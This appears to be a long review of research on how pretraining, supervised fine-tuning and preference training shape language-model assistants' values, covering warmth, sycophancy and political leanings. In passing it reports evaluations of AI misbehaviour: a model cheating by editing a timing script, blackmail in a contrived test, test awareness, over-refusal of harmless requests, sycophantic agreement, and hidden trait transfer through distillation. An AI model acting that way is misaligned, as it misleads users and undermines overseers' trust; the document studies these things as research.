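- **Dilemmas:** how often the model made the wrong decision in short scenarios about alignment, and how often it seemed aware of being in a test.
- **Refusals:** how often it refused harmless requests that looked harmful, and how often it answered harmful ones unsafely.
- **Cheating:** how often it cheated when asked to speed up a program, with a timing script that it was not allowed to edit.
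- **Ordinary use:** how often various behaviours appeared in its responses to 50,000 anonymized prompts from users of Google's AI Studio.

The team describes the two sets of results as "remarkably similar", which they had not expected. They conclude that most of Gemini's safety-relevant properties come from the combination of pretraining and SFT. They warn against overstating the finding for other model families and say it may not hold for future versions of Gemini.

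This is the best evidence that SFT's influence can survive a full commercial training process, but the team did not measure its influence on warmth or rigor. The figures from ordinary use are also uncertain, because the team believes that many of the behaviours its judge model flagged were false positives. Such errors would affect both versions and could hide a real difference between them. The comparison also doesn't separate the effects of SFT from those of pretraining. *Value Drifts* has the same limit, and *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) found that some character traits form early in pretraining and persist through all later stages.

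The evidence on sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users even when they are wrong, is more mixed. Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, tested 13 versions of open models, including some saved directly after SFT. Each model answered a multiple-choice question and was then told, "Are you sure? I don't think that's right." Base models largely kept their answers. Every post-trained version, including those with SFT alone, dropped correct answers more often than its base model, even when the two had been equally certain.

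This habit of giving in therefore begins no later than SFT in the model families where Yao and colleagues could check. A different kind of sycophancy, deferring to a claim in the original question, was present in the base models. Yao and colleagues also cite work by Blank and others in which giving in to similar challenges grew mainly during preference optimization, so stages after SFT may strengthen the habit.

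### What training on warmer answers does

If example answers set values, then training a model on warmer answers should make it warmer, and might change its other priorities too. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) instructed GPT-4o to make the assistant's replies in 1,617 publicly shared conversations sound warmer without changing their meaning or facts. They then fine-tuned five models, ranging from an 8-billion-parameter Llama to GPT-4o, on the rewritten conversations. Most of the gain in warmth came within two passes through the data.

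The warmer models made more factual errors. Their error rates rose by 8.6 percentage points on medical questions, 8.4 on a test of common falsehoods, 5.4 on conspiracy theories and 4.9 on trivia. The average increase was 7.4 points, from starting error rates between 4% and 35%. The paper's abstract gives increases of 10 to 30 points, well above these averages.

The gap between the warm and original models widened in situations where a kind person might soften the truth. It reached 11.9 points when the user expressed sadness, and 11 points when the user stated a wrong belief, such as that London is the capital of France. An anxious bakery owner who is sure the revenue forecast is sound would combine both.

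Fine-tuning can damage a model for reasons unrelated to warmth, so Ibrahim and colleagues ran a control. They had the same replies rewritten in a cold style, direct and emotionally neutral, and trained three of the larger models on them. Changes in error rates ranged from a rise of 3 points to a fall of 13, which suggests that the conversations and the training procedure did not cause the warm models' extra errors. The warm models' scores on general knowledge and mathematics also held up, except that the smallest model scored 8.6 points lower on general knowledge.

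Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026), in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*, argue that warmth is not the root cause of these declines. They believe a neutral baseline is needed to separate the effect of warm rewriting from that of the conversations themselves, so they also trained models on the original replies. They used 15,870 conversations from the same source and three models with about 8 billion parameters. Training on the original replies harmed the models about as much as training on the warm ones. On the medical, trivia and common-falsehood tests, the warm version of a model scored lower than the neutral version in four of nine comparisons, higher in four and the same in one.

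Shi and colleagues blame the losses on a mismatch between the training data and the tests. Long casual conversations, whatever their tone, prepare a model poorly for short factual questions. When they trained on 4,803 examples that resembled the tests, most of the losses shrank or disappeared.

Both groups may be right about their own models. The control in Ibrahim and colleagues' study used larger models, which fine-tuning tends to damage less, and the only model in that study to lose general knowledge was the same size as those that Shi and colleagues tested. Small models may lose accuracy from almost any mismatched data, which would hide a separate effect of warmth. Training large models on the unmodified replies would help settle this, but neither group did.

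Shi and colleagues' results also show a drawback of warmth that their title plays down. Using the better-matched data, they trained two versions of each model, one on warm answers to every prompt and the other on answers to the same prompts whose tone suited the task, such as direct for mathematics and firm for users' mistaken opinions. On a test of whether a model contradicts its own beliefs under pressure, the uniformly warm version was less honest in all three model families, scoring 0.27 against 0.42 for Llama, 0.22 against 0.51 for Qwen, and 0.55 against 0.62 for DeepSeek. The problem seems to be applying warmth everywhere, more than warmth itself.

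The tension also appears in current models without fine-tuning. *FIGS* (2026) instructed eight models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, to put accuracy first. All eight became less sycophantic, but seven more often failed to acknowledge users' feelings. Sonnet 4.6's warmth and its lower rigor could therefore plausibly have the same source in training, though none of these experiments involved it.

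Warmth fine-tuning only partly supports the view that SFT permanently fixes an assistant's values. It shows that a small set of example answers can have a large effect. But Ibrahim and colleagues started with assistants that had already been through post-training, and a later round of training easily changed the assistants' expressed values. The result therefore does not show that the first round of SFT has a lasting effect.

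### Why removing unwanted examples often fails

In a follow-up, the team at Google DeepMind reports that deleting the examples that show an unwanted trait is often a surprisingly poor way to remove the trait, though it should work if a model copies its examples. They studied three traits that Gemini acquires by the end of supervised fine-tuning (SFT): expressing distress when a user repeatedly tells it that it is wrong, doubting that the year is 2026, and resorting to blackmail in a contrived test scenario.

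The team replaced answers as well as deleting them. They took 10,000 prompts from the SFT data of Olmo 3, an open model that shows none of the three traits to the same degree, and trained the pretrained Gemini 3 Flash on different answers to those prompts. The date confusion and the blackmail persisted when the answers came from Gemini 3.1 Pro, but not when they were Olmo's original answers, which came from two other models. Answers by Kimi K2.5 and GLM 5.1 gave results in line with those models' own behaviour. Distress, however, fell when the prompts changed, and depended little on which model wrote the answers.

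The most telling tests changed the answers to small groups of prompts. Gemini's or Olmo's answer mentioned a date for 734 of the 10,000 prompts. Using Gemini's answers for only those prompts was enough to produce date confusion, and using Olmo's was enough to remove it. Deleting the same prompts had almost no effect. The same pattern held for blackmail with 540 prompts that involved role-play. In another test, Gemini's answers to 89 prompts, less than 1% of the data, increased blackmail.

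The team had begun with seven hypotheses about why filters fail, and these results count against several of them.

| Hypothesis | Why the trait would survive a filter | What the experiments suggest |
|---|---|---|
| Simple generalization | Mild versions of the trait escape the filter, and the model extends them | Still possible |
| Subliminal learning | Answers by a model with the same starting weights pass on its traits, even in unrelated text | Unlikely, since the two Gemini models had different starting weights |
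| Persona from pretraining | The examples tell the model that it is Gemini, and it adds what it read about Gemini in pretraining | Unlikely in its simple form, since the three traits behaved differently |
| Persona from post-training | The model infers what kind of assistant would write the remaining answers, including the trait | Still possible, with mild support |
| Gaps in the examples | The examples don't cover the situation, so the model falls back on pretraining | Possible for distress, unlikely for the other two |
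| Harmful prompts | Some prompts distort behaviour however good the answers are | Unlikely for date confusion and blackmail |
| Fixed by pretraining | No example answers could remove the trait | Wrong for date confusion and blackmail, which Olmo's answers removed |

Changing only the example answers made date confusion and blackmail appear or disappear, which strongly supports the view that example answers matter for those traits. But the same evidence undermines the simplest account of how they work, in which a model's profile matches the proportion of each stance in its data. If 67% of a dataset's relevant answers are supportive, deleting those answers may not remove the model's support, because the remaining answers may still suggest an assistant that would give it. Unlike replacing the answers, deleting them gives the model no examples of what to do instead, so its behavior depends on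 how it generalizes from the rest of its training.

Shi and colleagues' comparison comes close to testing whether warmth can be replaced. Using firm example answers instead of warm ones on the same prompts raised the Llama model's share of non-sycophantic choices from 3.7% to 9.6%, but the model still agreed with the user more than 90% of the time.

The values in example answers may come from earlier training, since many of these answers are now written by other language models that have been trained themselves. WildChat's refusals came from GPT-3.5, which had already had preference training. DeepMind's team points out that once reinforcement learning has given a teacher model some behaviour, SFT can pass it on to later models. An assistant can therefore pick up a trait entirely through imitation even though feedback on an earlier model created it.

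## The view that feedback and reward signals set an assistant's values

If example answers can carry traits that an earlier model acquired from feedback, feedback may matter more than a comparison of training stages suggests. Researchers who hold this view think comparisons and rewards change an assistant's values when they consistently favour one value over another. That would explain why, in *Value Drifts*, DPO changed stances far more when the compared answers expressed very different values than when it used standard preference data.

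There is also a mathematical reason to expect feedback to have large effects. A model trained on rewards can score higher by giving the favoured answer more often than people favoured it, whereas a model trained to imitate examples scores best by matching the proportions in them.

### Training on opinions in known proportions

The most controlled test is the October 2026 study by Liu and colleagues. They took multiple-choice questions from Pew Research Center surveys of US adults and kept those on which the majorities of two groups fall on opposite sides of the scale. They compared Democrats with Republicans on 200 questions, college graduates with people who have at most a high school education on 156, and evangelical Protestants with everyone else on 104. They treated each group's most common answer as its opinion.

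For each comparison, Liu and colleagues trained on half of the questions, in 25 reworded versions each, and used the other half to test whether a learned preference spread to new questions. They then prepared 11 mixtures, in which the share of favoured answers supplied by the first group ranged from 0% to 100% in steps of 10 percentage points.

The researchers trained three base models (Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 3 8B and OLMo 2 7B) in five ways: SFT alone, SFT then DPO, SFT then GRPO, and SFT then both DPO and GRPO, in each order. SFT always came first because the base models could not do the task and picked the first option almost every time. In the main experiment, only the final stage used the mixture being tested, and earlier stages used an even split.

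Two scores describe the outcome. The agreement score is the share of a model's answers that match the first group, ignoring answers that match neither:

agreement = matches with group 1 / (matches with group 1 + matches with group 2)

Amplification is agreement minus the first group's share of the training data when that share is above one half, and the share minus agreement when the share is below one half.

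Suppose 70% of the training answers are Democratic, and the trained model gives the Democratic answer to 90 of 100 questions and the Republican answer to the other 10. Its agreement score is 0.9 and its amplification is 0.9 − 0.7 = 0.2. A model that matched the mixture would score 0.7 and have no amplification. A model that always gave the Democratic answer would have an amplification of 0.3, the maximum for this mixture.

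### Which training orders amplify most

The table shows the results averaged over the three models and three comparisons. The highest possible average is 0.25. The last column comes from a separate experiment on undoing a preference.

| Order of training | Amplification on questions covered in training | Amplification on new questions | Partisan models that no mixture could rebalance |
|---|---|---|---|
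| SFT, DPO | 0.17 | −0.07 | at most 2 of 11 per base model |
| SFT | 0.15 | −0.05 | 0 of 33 |
| SFT, GRPO, DPO | 0.13 | −0.09 | 10 of 33 |
| SFT, GRPO | 0.09 | −0.08 | at most 2 of 11 per base model |
| SFT, DPO, GRPO | 0.04 | −0.10 | 17 of 33 |

Amplification was greatest when DPO followed SFT, and least when DPO and then GRPO followed it. The order of the training stages mattered more than the base model or the demographic groups compared. On new questions, the models still shifted towards the group that supplied more of the data, but by less than the data mixture leaned towards it, so average amplification was negative.

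The formula for the optimal model explains DPO's position. If one answer wins 70% of comparisons, the reward gap that fits those comparisons is log(0.7 / 0.3), or 0.847. Liu and colleagues set β to 0.1, so the optimal DPO model multiplies the answer's starting odds by exp(0.847 / 0.1), or about 4,800. Even a model that began undecided between the two answers would then give the majority answer almost every time.

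SFT should not amplify in this way, because the best imitation of a 70% mixture gives the majority answer a 70% probability. Much of SFT's score may come from how Liu and colleagues measured amplification. They counted only each model's most probable answer, so a model that put 70% on the majority answer to every question would score 1.0. When they used the full probabilities instead, amplification fell for all five orders, most for SFT, but remained above zero.

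That check can still overstate amplification, because the two groups often differ only slightly. If 55% of Democrats and 45% of Republicans choose an answer, a model that gives it a probability of 70% exceeds both groups' rates, and the revised score counts it as entirely Democratic. The evidence for DPO is firmer. DPO made models commit to one answer even when the training data was evenly split. On a scale from 0 to 1, their confidence was about 0.7 after SFT and DPO, but below 0.25 after SFT alone.

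The GRPO results are more surprising. Liu and colleagues used no KL penalty, so always giving the majority answer would earn the most reward and produce the maximum amplification. Training evidently stopped short of that. GRPO samples eight answers to each question, and when all eight pick the same option, the model learns almost nothing. Liu and colleagues suggest that DPO leaves a model so confident that this happens often, which would explain why GRPO after DPO amplified least.

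Reasoning before answering removed most of the amplification. In a second version of the experiment, the models learned to write out an argument before choosing an option. They still acquired preferences, but their agreement scores roughly tracked the mixture in the data. By the time they chose an option they were almost certain of it, so they probably made the choice during the reasoning, which can favor different options on different questions. Many current assistants reason before they reply, so the figures in the table may be too high for them.

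### How hard it is to undo a preference

Liu and colleagues also tried to remove preferences. They began with 11 Llama models that SFT had spread across the political range. The models' scores for agreement with the Democratic side ranged from 0.00 to 0.99, and the researchers tried to bring each score to 0.5.

A second round of SFT rebalanced every model, with a mixture between 40% and 60%. DPO on an even mixture left the models close to where they started. The formula also predicts this, because if each answer wins half of its comparisons, the reward gap is zero and the starting odds stay the same. To rebalance a strongly partisan model, DPO needed data in which the opposing side had a clear majority. When the researchers combined DPO and GRPO, some models stayed partisan at every mixture. Tests with Qwen and OLMo gave similar results, although the number of failures varied widely.

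A preference can also leave traces after later training has reversed it. The researchers took models that leaned Democratic after three stages of training, then trained them briefly on 40 Republican answers. Models that had leaned Republican after the first stage flipped 83% of their Democratic answers, compared with 28% for models that had leaned Democratic after that stage, even though the two kinds of model can look identical on a survey beforehand.

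These results only partly support the view that feedback sets an assistant's values. Feedback with a clear direction changed the models' preferences, often beyond the proportions in the data, but feedback without one mostly preserved the preferences from earlier training.

### Preferences that pass to other models

The learned preferences also spread through distillation, in which a smaller student model learns from a teacher model's answers. For each comparison and training order, Liu and colleagues chose two Llama teachers with opposite leanings. The teachers answered 5,000 questions from each of three tests, which covered common sense, general knowledge and school mathematics and didn't ask for opinions.

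Three smaller models then learned from these answers. In every combination of teacher, test and student, the student whose teacher leaned towards group 1 agreed with that group more than the other student did. The effect was largest when the teacher's training ended with GRPO directly after SFT, and smallest when it ended with DPO directly after SFT.

Two of the three students came from different model families than their teachers. This weakens Google DeepMind's argument against hidden transfer as a source of Gemini's traits, which relied on the two Gemini models having different starting weights. But Liu and colleagues' teachers were trained only on opinion questions, so they differ greatly from a finished assistant. If the effect holds for commercial models, a developer could pass one model's politics to another by having the first grade the second's arithmetic answers.

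### Training a model towards a chosen value

Answering survey questions is very different from everyday tasks such as giving feedback on a business plan. Arora, Schluter and colleagues (2026), in *How Value Induction Reshapes LLM Behaviour*, tested values closer to an assistant's everyday manner, such as empathy, honesty and curiosity. They labelled the values in four public preference datasets, including the two that had barely changed stances in *Value Drifts*. For each of 15 values, they kept the pairs of answers in which only one expressed the value, and marked that one as preferred.

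Their counts help explain why the unsorted data has so little effect. Where only one answer in a pair expressed empathy, it was the chosen answer 31,157 times and the rejected one 35,352 times. For creativity, the counts were 15,570 and 15,209. The pairs do differ in values, but about as often in one direction as in the other, so the effects largely cancel out. (The labels are imperfect. Human reviewers confirmed the target value in 77% of the answers they checked, but in only 38% of those labelled as empathetic.)

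Arora and colleagues used direct preference optimization (DPO) on eight versions of three open models and had each write 6,360 responses about political issues. They also tested a system prompt that told the model to express a target value. The table gives the share of responses that expressed the target value, averaged over the 15 values.

| Models | Neither | Instruction only | DPO only | Both |
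|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three base models | 1–2% | 1–2% | 5–11% | 19–27% |
| Five models after SFT or full post-training | about 3% | 16–54% | about 4% | 22–56% |

DPO had a clear effect on base models but little effect on models that had already been through post-training, even when every preference pair favoured the same value. A simple instruction changed the post-trained models far more. This is some evidence against the view that feedback sets values, though the training was fairly gentle. With β at 0.01 instead of 0.1, and the instruction still in place, the share of responses expressing fairness rose from 47% to 82%, and the share expressing privacy rose from 15% to 50%.

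Values with more training data did not necessarily appear in more responses. At the standard setting, justice appeared in half of the responses after training on 3,590 pairs, while curiosity appeared in 14% after training on 15,758. The test may have favoured some values, because political topics give a model more occasions to mention justice than to show curiosity.

Training a model towards one value also led it to express others. Models trained for creativity expressed innovation, and models trained for honesty expressed respect and transparency. Training for any of the 15 values made the models more empathetic and validating towards users. A developer who trains for honesty could therefore get an assistant that is also more likely to tell the bakery owner that her worries about the lease are understandable. Training for empathy, honesty or legality increased refusals of harmful requests,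 while training for creativity reduced them more than training for violence or deception did. But the researchers measured these side effects with the instruction still in the prompt, so they can't attribute them to DPO alone.

### What character training involves

Anthropic considers character training a likely cause of the differences between its models, but has not published the full method. Character training builds on constitutional AI, in which a model judges answers against written principles and those judgements become training data. *Open Character Training* (Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues, 2025) presents the first open version. The researchers wrote 11 short constitutions, each with about ten first-person statements. One statement, for a humorous assistant, is that it isn't afraid to tease gently.

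Training then had two steps:

1. A larger model, GLM 4.5 Air, answered prompts while following the constitution. The model in training answered the same prompts without it. DPO treated the larger model's answers as chosen and the smaller model's as rejected, which produced a large value gap by design.
2. The trained model wrote 10,000 reflections on its own character and held 2,000 conversations with itself. It then learned from these texts through SFT.

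To measure the result, Maiya and colleagues told a model to adopt one of two traits, such as "pedantic" or "supportive", without saying which. Another model judged which trait it had picked. After 25,000 choices, they ranked about 150 traits by how often the model preferred them. Before training, the rankings of Llama, Qwen and Gemma models had an average correlation of 0.44, where 1 would mean identical rankings. After the models were trained on a constitution for a loving assistant, it rose to 0.87.

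Character training can therefore remove much of the difference between models from three companies. However, the same large model, GLM, supplied the chosen answers for all three and judged their traits, so some of the similarity may come from GLM's style rather than the constitution.

The second step made the character more stable. In one test, the original model gave the first reply in a conversation and the trained model continued it. For Llama, a classifier's score for recognizing the intended character was 0.79 out of 1 after DPO alone and 0.95 after both steps. The finished character came from feedback and imitation together, so it is hard to credit either one alone.

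Later work suggests that such training needs to be extensive and that later training can still weaken its effects. *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* (2026) found that a Gemma model improved only after training on more than about 2 million tokens (pieces of text). *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (2026) found that rewarding beneficial traits helped a model keep its good behaviour when it was later trained on bad medical advice. The benefit was larger on broad tests of alignment than on health questions. But Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026), in *It's Just a Small Weapon*, found that later rewards for conflicting behaviour overrode much of what character training had taught.

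### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-known case of feedback changing a deployed assistant is the sycophantic version of GPT-4o. OpenAI finished releasing the update on Friday, April 25, 2025. By Sunday, the company had concluded that the model's behaviour was wrong and changed the system prompt to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

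In reinforcement learning, OpenAI combines reward signals for correctness, helpfulness, safety, compliance with the company's written rules and whether users like the answers. The thumbs ratings it added in the GPT‑4o update can favour agreeable answers. A bakery owner is more likely to click thumbs-up on praise than on a warning about the revenue forecast, even if the warning would have saved money a year later. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

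OpenAI did not isolate the thumbs signal as the cause. The update also changed how the model used memory and more recent data, and each change had looked beneficial when tested alone. The company's "early assessment" was that the changes may together have made the model more sycophantic by weakening the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. It had seen memory worsen sycophancy in some cases, but had no evidence that it did so generally. OpenAI reported no comparison of models trained with and without the thumbs signal. The episode is strong evidence that one round of post-training can change a deployed assistant's values, but weaker evidence about which part of the round did so.

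The checks before release failed partly because they shared the new signal's bias. OpenAI tested the update on a small group of users, who liked it, and the measures it looked at included their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but the release checks did not test for sycophancy, and the company went ahead.

OpenAI traced a later, more trivial quirk to a specific reward. Starting with GPT-5.1, its models mentioned goblins and similar creatures unusually often. According to The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*, an optional "Nerdy" personality produced 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of goblin mentions. Gizmodo's *The goblins came back to haunt us* reports that OpenAI compared training outputs and found one reward signal that scored answers with creature words higher than similar answers without them.

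The habit had meanwhile spread to responses outside that personality. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* says that the company removed the reward signal and filtered the training data, but GPT-5.5 had already started training and mentioned goblins more often than its predecessor. Mentioning goblins is hardly a value, but the case shows that a reward meant for one setting can change a model's behaviour in others, and that developers can sometimes trace the change to the reward by comparing outputs closely. Warmth would be harder to trace because no single word marks it.

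### Written rules that pull in two directions

Companies also base rewards on written specifications, which describe good answers for human raters and judge models. If the rules conflict, the ratings may conflict too. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) argue that such conflicts help explain why models differ.

The researchers drew random pairs from the 3,307 values in *Values in the Wild* and had language models write requests that force a choice between the two. After filtering, they had more than 300,000 scenarios. Twelve models answered them: five from Anthropic, five from OpenAI, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and xAI's Grok 4. Claude Opus 4 wrote a scale for each value in a scenario, from 0 for strong opposition to 6 for strong support, and the researchers used these scales to score every answer. For each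 scenario, they calculated the standard deviation of the twelve models' scores on each value and used the larger of the two as the measure of disagreement.

In one scenario, an internet company asks whether to charge poor rural communities less than wealthy cities. Claude Opus 4 argued strongly for lower prices on grounds of fairness, while GPT-4.1 stressed profitability. At least two models differed significantly in more than 220,000 scenarios, and most of the models diverged substantially in more than 70,000. Claude models gave more weight to ethical responsibility, OpenAI's models to efficiency and Gemini to emotional depth.

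Zhang and colleagues then had three language models vote on whether each answer from the five OpenAI models followed that company's specification. In the scenarios where the five disagreed least, all of them broke the rules 0.7% of the time, compared with 9.7% where they disagreed most. Some of these scenarios exposed contradictions in the specification. For example, if a request could serve either research or harm, helping may break a safety rule, while refusing breaks the rule to assume good intentions.

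Zhang and colleagues propose in their summary of the work that unclear rules produce mixed training signals, which lead models to behave in different ways. A specification might require an assistant to be both encouraging and honest without specifying which comes first when a business plan has a serious flaw. If 70% of raters reward the honest answer, preference training could turn that majority into a near-uniform habit, as DPO did with survey opinions. Another version trained with a slightly different group of raters could acquire the opposite habit from the same specification. Nobody has directly tested this combination of unclear rules and amplified majorities, but it would explain how small ambiguities lead to recognizable differences in character between models.

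The published figures only partly support this explanation. In a sample of scenarios on which five OpenAI models strongly disagreed, all five complied with the rules 18% of the time, so the rules allowed very different answers. All five failed 5% of the time, which may point to a contradiction in the rules. In the remaining 77%, some models complied and others didn't. The judges could usually tell acceptable answers from unacceptable ones there, which suggests the problem was more that training had failed to instil the rules than that the rules were unclear. The judges agreed only about 70% of the time, so this breakdown is approximate.

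Difficult questions might also cause both disagreement and rule-breaking, whatever rules the specification contains. Zhang and colleagues accept that they can't attribute the results to gaps in the rules alone, and they name pretraining data and alignment methods as other likely influences. GPT-4.1 and its smaller version, GPT-4.1 mini, disagreed strongly in more than 10,000 scenarios even though OpenAI trains both to follow the same specification.

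## The view that pretraining sets an assistant's values

GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini may already have differed before OpenAI trained either of them to follow its specification. Researchers who trace an assistant's values to pretraining think such early differences are common. In their view, post-training strengthens some of a base model's leanings and weakens others, but rarely creates new ones.

The great majority of the text a model learns from comes from pretraining. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues, 2026) builds on a theory that a model learns from this text to imitate many kinds of speaker, each with consistent values, and that post-training assembles the assistant from them. The mathematics of preference training gives this view some support, because a reward multiplies an answer's existing probability and so can do little for an answer the base model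 almost never gives.

The view also holds that a reward model's scores may reflect leanings from pretraining, because a reward model usually starts as a language model.

### "Love" and "Freedom" in ten reward models

Christian and colleagues tested this claim on ten leading open reward models, four from Google's Gemma 2 family and six from Meta's Llama 3 family. They used exhaustive token search, in which the reward model scores every entry in its vocabulary as the reply to a question with a one-word answer, so that no promising answer is missed.

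In the group's earlier work, a Gemma-based reward model scored variants of "Love" highest as answers to the question "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" A Llama-based one scored variants of "Freedom" highest, although the same developer had trained both on the same preference data.

The result from one question could be a fluke, so the researchers wrote 54 versions, half about the best thing and half about the worst. They compared how the models ranked 263 words from a dictionary that psychologists had validated. Some of the words concern agency, meaning individual goals ("success", "freedom"), and others communion, meaning relationships ("love", "family"). For the best thing, Llama-based models ranked agency words higher and communion words lower than Gemma-based models did. For the worst thing, both differences reversed.

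The effect sizes were 0.40 to 0.43 standard deviations, conventionally a medium effect. If the rankings followed bell curves, a random ranking from the group that favours a category would be higher than one from the other group about 61% of the time. The difference was clearer among the top ten words, which matter most because training pushes an assistant towards high scores. Both groups had more communion words than agency words there, but the gap was larger for Gemma-based models, which averaged five and zero, than for Llama-based models, which averaged 3.67 and 2.33.

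The reversal for "worst" is important evidence because a reward model that simply scored familiar words highly would rank "love" near the top for both questions. Something like this may have happened with a second dictionary, which covers five moral categories. Llama-based models ranked authority words higher than Gemma-based models did, and Gemma-based models ranked loyalty and sanctity words higher, whether the question asked for the best thing or the worst. Those three results are therefore little evidence about values. Words about care did reverse, with Gemma-based models favouring them as answers to "best".

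Christian and colleagues then looked for the same split in the underlying language models. They compared the probabilities that Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B gave to 82 agency and communion nouns. The post-trained, instruction-tuned versions differed in the same way as the reward models. The versions that had only been pretrained also showed this split, so post-training cannot be its only source.

### Reading the difference between two models as a reward

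Preference training uses a reward to turn a reference model into a tuned one. Christian and colleagues reversed the calculation. For any two models, they asked which reward would have turned the first into the second:

implicit reward of an answer = β × log(probability in model 2 / probability in model 1) + constant

The constant is the same for every answer to a given prompt, so it doesn't affect the ranking. The formula works even if neither model was trained from the other, as with Gemma and Llama.

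In practice, the log ratio is badly distorted by junk. A meaningless word fragment might have a probability of one in a billion in the first model and one in a million in the second. The ratio is 1,000, which can exceed the ratio for any real answer, yet neither model would ever produce the fragment. Christian and colleagues therefore weight the log ratio by the answer's average probability in the two models:

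weighted score = ½ × (p₁ + p₂) × (log p₂ − log p₁)

An invented example shows how the weighting works.

| Answer | Probability in model 1 | Probability in model 2 | Log ratio | Weighted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freedom | 5% | 40% | 2.08 | 0.47 |
| Love | 60% | 20% | −1.10 | −0.44 |
| Meaningless fragment | 0.0000001% | 0.0001% | 6.91 | 0.000003 |

To check the weighted score, the researchers fine-tuned a Gemma model to answer with one of ten words about authority, such as "obedience" and "duty". When they compared the original model with the fine-tuned one, all ten words were at the top of the ranking.

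They then treated Gemma 2 2B as the first model and Llama 3.2 3B as the second. Among more than 85,000 vocabulary entries, "Freedom" had the highest score, at 0.50, and "Love" had the second lowest, at −0.39, just above a formatting mark. Across 21 pairings of Llama and Gemma models with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters, "Freedom" always scored above "Love", and the gap generally grew with model size. However, these models were instruction-tuned, so part of the gap may come from Google's and Meta's post-training.

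### How much preference data shrinks the inherited difference

The ten public reward models differ in more than their base models, so Christian and colleagues ran a controlled comparison. They trained their own reward models from Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B, with identical settings and data. One pair learned from about 77,000 preference judgements in a dataset called Skywork. Others learned from 13,000, 27,000, 53,000 or 106,000 judgements in a separate collection.

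In the Skywork runs, the gap between the two reward models was widest at the start. It narrowed over roughly the first third of training, then levelled off without closing. In the runs that varied the amount of data, removing most of the difference took about 100,000 judgements. The two standard preference datasets in *Value Drifts* have about 61,000 pairs each, so a developer using only one of them could expect some of the difference to remain.

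Even 100,000 judgements did not always remove the differences between reward models. One that the researchers built from Qwen 2.5 favoured communion even more than the Gemma one did, and it still differed from the other two after 106,000 judgements. Two reward models from another group still differed strikingly after more than 630,000. That group had used a method designed to preserve the language model's ability to write text, which may also preserve its leanings.

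These runs began with instruction-tuned models, so "inherited" here means inherited from everything before reward training. The study measured scores for short answers but did not train assistants on those scores. It is therefore strong evidence that a reward model is not a neutral record of people's choices, but weaker evidence about how a bakery owner's feedback would change. If the scores do affect assistants trained on them, pretraining influences an assistant through both the reference model and the reward. A KL penalty cannot fix this, because it keeps the assistant close to a reference model that has its own inherited leanings.

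### Exchanging the base model and the training data

If pretraining matters more than later data, two models with the same base should resemble each other more than two models with the same fine-tuning data. To test this, Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, fine-tuned two pretrained models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, each on its own instruction data and on the other's, running each combination three times with different random seeds. They then measured 32 cognitive biases, such as a tendency to give higher estimates after seeing a high number.

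The models' cognitive biases grouped mainly by pretraining. On a standard measure of how well a grouping fits, where 1 is perfect and 0 means no real groups, grouping by base model scored 0.104, compared with 0.028 for instruction data. Both values are low, so much of the variation followed neither. Base model also scored higher than instruction data among versions of Llama 2 and Mistral that other developers had fine-tuned. OLMo and T5 have different architectures as well as different pretraining, which could account for some of what the study credits to pretraining. The study also measured cognitive biases, which are not values.

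A study of tact comes closer to warmth and rigor. Murthy, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive models can reveal interpretable value trade-offs in language models*, described situations such as one in which a speaker privately rates a friend's cake between one and five stars. The model chose what the speaker would say from eight options, including indirect ones like "not amazing". The researchers fitted the choices with a formula from research on human politeness:

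value of a remark = w₁ × information + w₂ × kindness + w₃ × impression

Information is how well the listener could infer the true rating from the remark, and kindness is how good the inferred rating would be for the listener. Impression is how well the remark conveys the balance of honesty and kindness that the speaker wants to project. A remark's probability rises exponentially with its value, so researchers can estimate the weights on these three terms from many choices of remark.

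Murthy and colleagues trained Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.1 with each combination of dataset (UltraFeedback or HH-RLHF) and method (DPO or PPO). Qwen gave more weight to information than Llama did under both datasets and both methods. UltraFeedback led both models to give more weight to information, and HH-RLHF led them to give more weight to kindness, but the weights they gave these values did not converge. Most of the change came in the first quarter of training.

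The PPO results fit this view less well. With PPO, all four combinations ended with a similar balance between honesty and kindness in the impression they projected, whereas with DPO the two models remained different. A possible reason is that every PPO run used the same reward model. Both "base" models in this study were also instruction-tuned, so Qwen's bluntness could come from its developer's post-training. The swap between OLMo and T5 avoids that problem but measures something less closely related to values.

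### Political leanings in the training data

Few companies publish their pretraining data, but for some open models researchers can compare that data with what the model expresses. In *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025) sampled six datasets used to train the Olmo 3, Falcon 2 and Pythia models. Two language models classified each document as left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral.

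For a finer comparison, another model classified documents as supporting or opposing eight policies, such as a larger welfare state or stricter limits on migration. A dataset's stance on a policy is the number of supporting documents minus the number of opposing ones, divided by their sum. For example, 80 supporting and 20 opposing documents give a stance of 0.6. The researchers measured the models' stances using 239 statements from European voting-advice websites. They wrote each statement in 72 versions and collected 30 answers per version.

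| Dataset | Use | Left-leaning | Right-leaning | Ratio | Correlation with the model's stances |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dolma 3 | Olmo 3, pretraining | 3.84% | 2.17% | 1.77 | 0.92 |
| Dolmino 3 | Olmo 3, end of pretraining | 3.06% | 1.85% | 1.66 | 0.91 |
| RefinedWeb | Falcon 2, pretraining | 3.13% | 1.38% | 2.27 | 0.88 |
| The Pile | Pythia, pretraining | 4.46% | 1.75% | 2.55 | 0.66 (not significant) |
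| Olmo 3 SFT data | Olmo 3, SFT | 2.27% | 0.36% | 6.28 | 0.96 |
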